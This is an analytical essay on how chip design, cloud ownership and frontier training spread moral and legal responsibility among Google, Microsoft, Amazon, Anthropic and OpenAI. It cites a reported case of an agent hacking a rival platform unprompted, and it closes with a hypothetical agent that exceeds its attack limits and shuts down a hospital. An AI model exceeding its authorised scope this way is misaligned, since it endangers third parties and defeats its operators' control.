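# Moral responsibility of AI companies that design chips, run clouds and train frontier models

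## The AI supply chain and what it means to be responsible for a risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models anyone has trained, and training one takes a very large amount of computing. In a fragmented supply chain, the developer rents servers from a cloud company, which has filled them with chips that a third company designed. An integrated developer designs the chips and runs the cloud itself. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models in its own cloud on TPUs, which are AI chips it designs.

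Suppose a model helps someone cause a disaster, or only makes one more likely. If a lab trained the model on rented servers, at least three companies contributed (the chip designer, the cloud provider and the lab), and each can blame the others. If the model is Gemini, Google fills all three roles. Google may then bear more responsibility than three separate companies would have borne between them, or it may bear the same total. Amazon and Microsoft fall between these two cases. Like Google, they are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale and rent out computing, and they have their own chips and models. But they have also invested in partner labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have other owners too and buy computing from Amazon and Microsoft.

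Splitting the work between companies is fairly recent. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes early machine learning as the work of single organisations, often single researchers, who collected the data, built the model and tested it themselves. Outsourcing began with datasets and data labelling, then spread to training. It became common after 2022, when general-purpose models let a business build on somebody else's model instead of training its own. An integrated developer therefore partly resembles those early organisations, though the early researchers did not design their own chips.

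### From the lithography machine to the user

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the industry as a network of specialised trades rather than a single line; making a chip can alone take more than a thousand process steps. But seven steps are enough to show who makes which decisions.

The Dutch company ASML is furthest upstream, meaning furthest from the user. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It decides how many machines to build and, within the limits of its export licences, which chipmakers get them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that other companies design, and it decides whose designs get its scarce capacity. Chip designers decide which calculations a chip does fast, how much memory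 it can reach and how many chips can work together as one machine. Nvidia is the main company that designs AI chips for sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres, called the TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. They don't do all of this work in-house, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that Broadcom co-designs chips with Google.

The chips then go into a data centre. Its operator decides where to build, which customers get computing power, and what its terms of service forbid. During training, the developer decides the model's size, training data and intended behaviour, and which test results would lead it to stop training. At release, the developer decides whether to give outsiders access to the model, and whether to provide it as a service, which the developer can monitor and withdraw, or as files, which it cannot recall. In the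 final stage, use, other businesses may adapt the model before users decide what to ask of it.

With AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the user decides less than that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user sets the goal while the system picks the means, which can surprise everyone. It cites a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. It also uses the term "recipient" for the person at the end of the chain, who is affected by what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

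No company owns the whole chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, and trains and releases models, but it still depends on other companies for factories and lithography machines. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is using competition authorities' standard index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced lithography scores 10,000, and the packaging that joins chips to their memory scores 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. If a hyperscaler turned a customer away, a rival cloud or model company could therefore take over, but ASML has no rival in advanced lithography.

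Knowledge about AI systems is as scattered along the supply chain as ownership is. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them, while users know what they want the model for but may never hear about the failure modes. Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy. Others exist because the danger arises only when the parts are combined, so nobody could have passed on a warning. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one controls the whole chain and that regulators would be wrong to place every duty on one party. However, they had separate developers, deployers and users in mind. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which maps about 9,700 organisations, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) observe that one company often holds several roles at once, such as a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes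 applications.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People mean different things when they call a company responsible, and they can switch meanings in the middle of an argument without anyone noticing. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. If chips, electricity, data and code together sufficed to produce a model, and the rest would not have been enough without the chips, then the chip designer is a cause of the model. By the same reasoning so is ASML, whose machines are used to make the chips. A cause need not be the main one, or even a person; a storm can be a cause. Showing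 that Google's chips were among the causes of a harm therefore establishes very little about Google's moral responsibility for it.

To be morally responsible for an outcome, an actor must have helped cause it, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives nearly the same conditions. An actor who meets them owes other people an account of its reasons. On Porter and colleagues' view, the actor is to blame only if it also fell short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. A company could thus be morally responsible for a risk without being to blame for it, if it took the risk knowingly and for good enough reasons.

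Porter and colleagues say a company can itself be morally responsible, but only in a weak sense, in which its agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. This weak sense is enough for comparing Google with a lab that rents Google's servers, since the doubt about whether companies can be responsible applies to both.

Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In negligence, the most common ground for compensation claims in common-law countries, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of the kind the duty covers. Other rules do not require fault, so a company can owe compensation for harm it could hardly have prevented. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing, for example, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the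 European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends liability without fault to the makers of defective components and software.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but they did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented failures in its engineering. Porter and colleagues take the case as a warning that blame tends to fall on the last human in the chain, even when others deserve it too.

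AI experts tend to place responsibility further upstream than those prosecutors did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible each kind of actor is for addressing 24 risks from AI. Its definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose models got median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and standards bodies got similar ratings. Companies that provide computing, cloud services and data got comparatively low ratings.

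But the experts rated roles, not companies, and Google is both a developer and a cloud provider. Perhaps running a cloud adds nothing to the responsibility Google already has as a developer. Or perhaps the experts gave cloud companies low ratings because they imagined another company training the models. In that case, we can learn little from the ratings about a developer that runs its own cloud.

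### Causing a harm and imposing a risk

Complaints about frontier models are usually about harms that have not happened and may never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) shows how such a complaint can still be valid with the example of someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anybody is below. If the brick lands on empty pavement, the thrower has harmed no one but has still done wrong by imposing a risk on whoever might have been walking there. To be responsible for a risk is to have raised the chance of a harm, with enough control and foresight to answer for doing so. This responsibility does not depend on the harm occurring, whereas liability to compensate generally does.

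It is hard to say when imposing a risk wrongs someone. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be for imposing the risk not to violate the victim's rights, and he found no convincing cut-off. If stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, then harms have no minimum size, and it is unclear why probabilities should have one. Yet a right against every increase in risk would forbid driving a car through a town. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that each person has a right against being exposed to risk, but that other considerations, often fair exchange, can outweigh it. Drivers may endanger one another because the permission is mutual and the arrangement leaves them all better off. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) takes another approach and distinguishes two ideas of risk, one based on how probable the harm is and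 the other on how far it would depart from the normal course of things.

Frontier training doesn't fit well with the idea of fair exchange, which is why people discuss it as the imposition of a catastrophic risk. A more capable model may be good at designing weapons, breaking into computers or deceiving people. Someone could misuse those abilities, or the system could use them for ends that nobody intended. A catastrophe would affect people who never used the model, didn't consent to its training and have no comparable risk to impose in return. They might also gain a great deal from AI, in medicine for example, but the developer has decided for them what risk to accept in exchange for those benefits.

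*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists people who have voiced worry about an existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. They include the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, which Google bought. Some of the people who are worried have therefore been training the models themselves. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as broadly able as a person, to show that the risks are manageable.

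Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent on average if companies and governments add no new precautions, and at 12 per cent if they take practical ones. The survey counted losses of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, so these figures can include accidents that kill no one. In an earlier forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. All these estimates are opinions, because there is no record of past cases to base them on.

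Many people reject the whole discussion. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects their arguments, including the claim that the problem is science fiction. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats talk of "alleged existential risks" as part of the story companies and investors use to present building AGI as a moral duty. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but complains in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* that visions of salvation and of extinction both miss the real questions of responsibility.

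The sceptics may be right about the size of the risk, but the question about Google would remain. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still ask who is responsible for a model that helps a gang shut down a hospital. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on a high probability either, since no town would license a factory that had a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone in the town.

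### Causal distance and the intermediary excuse

If ASML is a cause of every frontier model, we need a way to separate the causes that matter morally from those that hardly do. Much of the argument about suppliers concerns causal distance, which is how remote an act is from a harm. Causal distance does not depend on physical distance or time, although acting from far away can weaken a person's sense of responsibility. It also does not depend on the number of steps between the act and the harm. Someone who sends poison through four couriers, none of whom knows what is in the parcel, is as close to the death as someone who hands it over in person.

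The couriers add no causal distance because they never choose to poison anyone. A customer who buys a kitchen knife and later stabs somebody does add distance between the seller and the harm, because the customer chooses to stab. The first component of causal distance is therefore the free choices that other people make between the act and the harm. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act and often treat it as breaking the causal link.

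The second is specificity, or how closely the contribution is suited to the harmful use rather than to other uses. Electricity can serve almost any purpose. An AI chip has a narrower range of uses, and a model tuned to write malware has few uses beyond that.

The third is what the actor knew, or could have found out, about where its contribution would end up. These factors can support different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a shop sells an ordinary kitchen knife to a man who has just said whom he means to stab. The knife has many other uses, and the man still has to choose whether to act, but few people would call the shop remote from what follows.

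The intermediary excuse appeals to this distance. In its simplest form, a company claims that it only supplied an input and someone else chose what to do with it. People in AI already reason this way. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) describes interviews in which developers high in the supply chain thought their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unequipped to repair the flaws they had inherited. Companies have made a similar excuse about their suppliers. After pictures of children sewing its shoes appeared in the early 1990s, Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, and accepted it only under public pressure.

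When a lab rents its servers, the chip designer can excuse itself by saying the cloud company is responsible for a risk, the cloud company can say the same of the lab, and the lab of its users. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so the first two excuses would only shift responsibility from one of its departments to another.

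## What Google, Microsoft and Amazon own, and what they control by contract

Amazon's position is harder to describe than Google's. Amazon owns servers on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. It also owns more than a seventh of Anthropic's shares, but these carry no voting rights. Whether Amazon is more like Google or an ordinary landlord depends on what ownership involves.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the founding paper of the property-rights theory of the firm, that no contract can provide for everything that might happen. A cloud company and a lab can agree on a price, a number of chips and a delivery date, but they may not have agreed on what to do if the lab finds, halfway through a training run, that its model can help design a virus. Grossman and Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever has the right to decide how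 to use it in the cases that contracts and laws leave open, and they called this right residual control. In the insurance trade, one of their examples, either the insurer or the agent may own the list of customers. The insurer can send a different agent to the same households next year only if it owns the list.

Grossman and Hart wanted to explain why companies merge, but their test also helps assign blame, because moral responsibility requires a real choice, and whoever held residual control had that choice. They also kept control separate from income. A shareholder without a vote, for example, profits from decisions that other people make. So for each company we need to know who decides whether a training run happens, who can stop it, and who profits from it.

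Owning one asset in the supply chain does not by itself give a company control over the others. A company that owns only the servers can refuse to run a model on them, but it needs a contractual right to choose the model's training data or demand its safety test results.

### Google

Google began designing TPUs more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* by Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure. Google released four eighth-generation TPU systems in 2026, and it uses TPUs both to train Gemini and to run it for users. It can start or stop a Gemini training run without another company's consent, and it keeps the profits.

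Google's management also decides how many chips Gemini's training gets. In *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, Ghoshal (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026 that Google's "first priority" in allocating its chips was what it needed "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development". Gemini's developers only have to persuade their own executives, while a lab that rents its servers has to bargain for them with a company that has other customers.

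Google still depends on TSMC, which makes its TPUs, and on Broadcom, and either could delay the next generation. Their power over Google is limited, though. TSMC allocates its factory capacity long before anyone knows which model will run on the chips, and if it refused Google's orders, the TPUs already in Google's data centres would keep working.

Google also rents computing capacity from a competitor. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for capacity that includes about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Says Google is Interested in Renting More Computing Capacity From SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in late November that Google was interested in renting more. Euronews' *Google rents SpaceX/AI supercomputers for $920M a month, ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX gained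 some very large data centres when it acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. xAI trains the Grok models, which compete with Google's Gemini.

Google's deal with SpaceX for computing capacity is worth about $30 billion, but it barely reduces Google's control over training. The Next Web reports that Google described the capacity as a bridge to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses. If SpaceX withdrew the machines, Google might have to turn some customers away, but it would still own Gemini and the TPUs it trains on.

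Google also supplies its TPUs to outside customers. Vahdat counts nearly 100, including frontier labs, trading firms and universities. Most rent the chips through Google's cloud, but in the second quarter of 2026 Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time. Ghoshal notes that Google did not name the buyers and still keeps most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out.

Google keeps much more residual control over a chip it rents out than over one it sells, though the two look much the same in its accounts. It can cut off a tenant who breaks its terms of service. Once a TPU is sold and installed in someone else's building, the buyer decides on any use the sale contract doesn't cover. Google is an integrated developer when it trains Gemini, a landlord when it rents out TPUs, and only a supplier when it sells them. The label "integrated developer" describes a company's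 relation to a particular model, so Google's size doesn't change its relation to a model that someone else trains on a TPU Google has sold.

### Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and for years relied on it for frontier models, partly because its contract left it little choice. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft owned the servers it ran the models on, but if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft risked losing access to every later model. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration.

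The two companies replaced that contract in October 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, it may pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and an independent panel of experts has to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. OpenAI kept an unusual power over Microsoft's models, because limits on computing would apply to them if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before such a declaration. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so the limits constrained future models more than current ones. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before any rival.

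Microsoft still had some exclusive rights when OpenAI began to work with Amazon. The two partners, Microsoft and OpenAI, stated jointly that Azure would continue to host "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models, meaning requests from other companies' software in which the model keeps no memory of earlier ones. That arrangement ended in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, but OpenAI may now also license them to others.

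Microsoft cannot order OpenAI to start or stop a training run. It held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new for-profit company after the October 2025 reorganisation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. But Mohamed (2025) points out in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls that company.

Microsoft's licence gives it more say over OpenAI's models than its shares do. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to the models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. These rights let Microsoft build models it did not train into its own products and decide who may use those products. If one of them causes harm, Microsoft will have chosen to release it, so it can hardly claim that it only supplied OpenAI with data centres.

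Microsoft also profits from OpenAI by selling it computing, owning a stake in it, and receiving a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. In April 2026 the revenue-share payments stopped depending on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them.

The new terms freed Microsoft to compete with OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) compares them to a rewritten prenuptial agreement. In November 2026 Microsoft released seven of its own models, called MAI. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that one of them, MAI Code 2, achieves 98 per cent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. Microsoft's security model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. Microsoft is selling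 these models largely on price, and nearly matching OpenAI's model at coding does not amount to training the most capable model in the world. But Microsoft alone decides which MAI models to train and when to release them, so it has the same control over them as Google has over Gemini.

Microsoft is less integrated in chips. It introduced the Maia 200 in January 2026 mainly to run finished models rather than train new ones, and it still relies on Nvidia. It also rents some computing capacity from other companies, and in late October it told investors that some of this capacity was arriving later than planned, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

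### Amazon

Amazon designs the Trainium chip, runs the largest cloud and trains the Nova family of models. In December 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the Nova team, the chip designers and the company's quantum computing researchers into one organisation under the executive Peter DeSantis. Amazon makes the decisions about Nova's training, can stop it and keeps the profits, as Google does with Gemini.

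But Amazon has also invested heavily in other companies that develop models. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon's cloud over seven years. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to use Trainium chips on a large scale. Amazon thus became an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic while selling its own Nova models in competition with theirs.

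### Anthropic's suppliers, who are also its shareholders

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to disclose terms that partners usually keep private. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all. Amazon cannot convert them while its stake is above 12 per cent unless it waives that cap, which it chose not to do for the sale.

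None of these shares carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator before the sale, the company's seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. However power is balanced between them, the founders and trustees decide whether to train a new Claude model, and Amazon and Google have no vote on it.

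Google, Microsoft and Amazon own many of the machines, so in principle they could refuse to run a training job they thought dangerous, if their contracts left the matter open. This threat would be weaker against Anthropic because it has several suppliers. Losing any one of them would set Anthropic back, but it could go on training with the rest. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, finds that more of Anthropic's spending will go to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft.

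SpaceX has the clearest published right to stop supplying Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which trains a rival model, could then take away a large part of Anthropic's computing for any reason.

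Anthropic has much less freedom to leave the three big clouds. It must pay them minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

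The sums come from Anthropic's amended filing, and Sean calculated the averages by spreading each sum evenly over the length of its contract. The three minimums make up about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Zinner adds that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

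These contracts give the clouds no say over training runs, but they make a pause in training expensive, though still possible. If Anthropic decided on safety grounds to train nothing new for a year, it would still owe the three clouds about $34 billion, based on Sean's averages. It could pay, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it could use the idle servers to run its existing models for customers.

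The investors' money also arrives faster if Anthropic grows. Amazon promised up to $15 billion of further financing in April 2026, in steps of $5 billion that depend on milestones in computing capacity. Google promised up to $20 billion in March and can hold back part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The backers designed these terms so that Anthropic could lose access to some of the financing if it slowed down, although none of the deals requires it to train a larger model.

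Amazon and Google also earn money when customers use Claude. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and the three companies keep a fee on each sale. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic as saying that they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic acknowledges that this creates conflicts of interest, including over who gets scarce computing power.

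These companies have so many roles that it is hard to say who supplies whom. Cen and colleagues draw the AI industry as a network, with an arrow from each supplier to each customer, and point out that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their meaning wherever the arrows form a loop. Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, and Google's cloud sells Claude to businesses and passes most of the proceeds back to Anthropic. A company that defends itself as a distant supplier assumes it is at the far end of a chain, but this loop has no far end.

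A cloud company can influence a lab without having a vote. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies equity, rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted, to exercise certain kinds of control, or to be an exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The investors could also get sensitive technical and business information unavailable to outsiders.

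That last right matters for moral responsibility because an investor that knows what a lab is building can less easily claim ignorance than an ordinary landlord can. However, the FTC studied contracts that the companies have since amended or replaced, and the public versions of the new ones are incomplete. Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's. We can therefore be confident that Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, but much less confident that they have no other way to influence what it trains.

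### From full ownership to plain supply

Other companies combine chips, clouds and models in different ways. Alibaba comes closest to Google. It designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, runs a large cloud and trains the Qwen models. It has published the weights of many of these models, and owning chips and a cloud doesn't let it decide who uses a model once the weights are public. SpaceX owns data centres and, through xAI, the Grok models, but its data centres mostly use Nvidia's chips.

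OpenAI is moving from models into chips, the opposite direction from the cloud companies. In October 2025 it announced that it would design its own AI chips and develop them with Broadcom, aiming to install enough to draw 10 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Having its own chips would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia's designs, but the company would still need factories to make them and data centres to house them.

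The table below starts with arrangements where one company owns nearly everything and ends with those where it only sells an input. The third column leaves out governments, which can stop any of these companies by law.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a training run | Which companies can stop it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google training Gemini | Google | Google; TSMC could only hold up future chips | Google |
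| Alibaba training Qwen | Alibaba | Alibaba, though it cannot recall weights it has published | Alibaba, and anyone who builds on the published weights |
| Amazon training Nova | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Microsoft training MAI models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, and the chipmakers it buys from |
| SpaceX/xAI training Grok | SpaceX | SpaceX; Nvidia could only hold up future chips | SpaceX, and Nvidia through chip sales |
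| OpenAI training on its own chip | OpenAI | OpenAI, and whoever owns the data centre | OpenAI and its shareholders, and Broadcom |
| OpenAI training on Azure | OpenAI | OpenAI; Microsoft could withhold only its own servers | OpenAI, and Microsoft through shares, cloud fees and a share of revenue |
| Anthropic training on Amazon's or Google's servers | Anthropic | Anthropic; each cloud could withhold only its own servers | Anthropic, and both clouds through shares, cloud fees and sales of Claude |
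| Anthropic training on SpaceX's servers | Anthropic | Anthropic; SpaceX can withdraw its servers on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Anthropic, and SpaceX through rent |
| A lab training on chips it has bought from Nvidia or Google | The lab | The lab | The lab, and the seller through the price of the chips |

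## How integration shortens the path from chip design to risk

Google decides what its TPUs are for, which models train on them and when to release the results, so no other company's choice comes between its chips and Gemini. Whether this brings Google's chip design causally closer to a harm involving Gemini depends on how other people's choices weaken a causal link. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that another person's free choice can break the causal chain completely. Michael Moore, also a legal philosopher, thinks that a cause's contribution only shrinks a little with each event. Integration therefore makes a large difference if Hart and Honoré are right and almost none if Moore is.

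### Broken chains

*Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré's study of how courts and ordinary speakers talk about causes, starts from the idea that a cause must at least be something the effect depended on. But every event depends on countless things, as a house fire depends on oxygen, so Hart and Honoré count only free and informed human acts and freak natural coincidences as causes. They treat everything else as background. Such an act or coincidence causes a harm only if no other one comes between it and the harm. If another does, the earlier one becomes background too.

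Moore illustrates the doctrine in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* with a man who puts explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A passing stranger relights it because he would enjoy an explosion. The guard dies as the first man expected, but under standard legal doctrine the first man did not cause the death.

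The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied similar reasoning to a supplier in 2007. Simon Kennedy had supplied heroin to a man who injected it himself and died. According to WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the court held that a drug supplier is never guilty of manslaughter in such a case if the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult.

Honoré defended this way of thinking in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law*. When a student passes an exam, the parents, teachers and doctor all made the success possible. If they had caused it as much as the student did, the success would no longer belong specially to the student. By the same reasoning, if Nvidia shared responsibility for every disaster involving a model trained on its hardware, it would also share credit for every proof and drug that such models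 discover.

A later choice breaks the causal chain only under certain conditions. In Hart and Honoré's formula, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes, the second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created and must not be "acting in concert with him". Moore finds further conditions in court decisions. The second person must have a motive that the first did not supply and must not be acting under threats. He must also usually intend the harm or be reckless about it, rather than merely careless.

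Courts do not apply the formula consistently. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a gunman who used a hostage as a shield when he fired at police, who shot back and killed her. The officer's shot was free enough to make the police liable for negligence, but the gunman was still responsible for her death. The man who died in the heroin case was an addict craving his next dose, and few people would call his choice free. The article concludes that courts should weigh several factors, including whether the first person's conduct created the kind of danger that the law was meant to prevent. These are good reasons not to apply the formula mechanically, but it fits a frontier lab better than it fit the addict, because a lab has lawyers, safety researchers and often months to decide.

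### Fading causes

Moore argued in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes through more events, rather than being broken by a single act. Somebody may be losing business today who would not be if Caesar had never crossed the Rubicon, but so many events have happened in between that Caesar's contribution has dwindled to nothing. On this view, another person's choice reduces the first person's responsibility only because it adds events to the chain. Equally close causes can also differ in size. If two attackers wound a victim who then bleeds to death, the one who drew more blood contributed more.

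Merging companies hardly changes the number of events Moore counts. After an engineer finishes designing a TPU or an Nvidia chip, much the same events follow: a factory makes the chip, technicians install it, researchers write training code, and someone releases a model. Google skips a few sales negotiations. Counting events therefore gives us almost no reason to think integration shortens the path.

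But probably no one could do the counting. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, points out that events have parts. A wedding contains the vows, the hymns and each of the bride's steps, and unless there is a natural place to stop dividing, any stretch of time contains infinitely many events. Causation also doesn't reliably fade over time. Moore would excuse a streetcar driver who sped early in his journey and so happened to be passing a tree when it fell on a passenger. Yet a New Zealand tribunal hears Maori claims about government acts going back to 1840. Beebee doubts that any single measure could fit both cases.

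Beebee accepts that we can rank causes within one case. Someone who loads a gun is further from the death than the person who fires it. By the same reasoning, a chip designer is further from a model's harms than the lab that trained it. But we cannot use a ranking within one chain to judge whether Google's chip designers are closer to Gemini's harms than Nvidia's are to a different model's harms. That comparison would need a common scale, which Moore has not supplied.

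Other critics doubt the theory's foundations. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that Moore relies too much on his own intuitions, and Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, finds that treating causation as a matter of degree has counterintuitive results. For example, when the parcel of poison is sent through four unknowing couriers, each courier adds events to the causal chain and so should make the sender slightly less of a cause, unless the sender's intention makes up for it.

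If causes fade gradually, somebody has to choose where responsibility stops, and the choice may have little to do with causation. Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a rule under which a railway paid only for the houses its sparks ignited directly, even if the fire went on to burn down the town. The rule's defenders wanted to protect a young industry from ruin. A court that stopped every claim at the lab to avoid burdening chipmakers might be limiting responsibility for the same reason.

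Moore is right that remoteness is often a matter of degree. But Hart and Honoré better explain why the stranger with the match matters and the couriers don't, a distinction needed to compare Google with a chain of separate companies.

### One harm, traced twice

Suppose a business asks an AI agent to look for weak points in its own network. The agent finds a supplier's connection to a hospital, breaks into the hospital's systems and shuts them down, and two patients die. Nobody wanted this, but the developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored limits on what it was allowed to attack.

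| Decision | Separate companies | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Design the chip | Chip vendor | Google |
| Buy or order the chips and install them | Cloud company | Google |
| Provide servers for the training run | Cloud company | Google |
| Train the model | Lab | Google |
| Release it despite the test results | Lab | Google |
| Set the agent its task | User | User |

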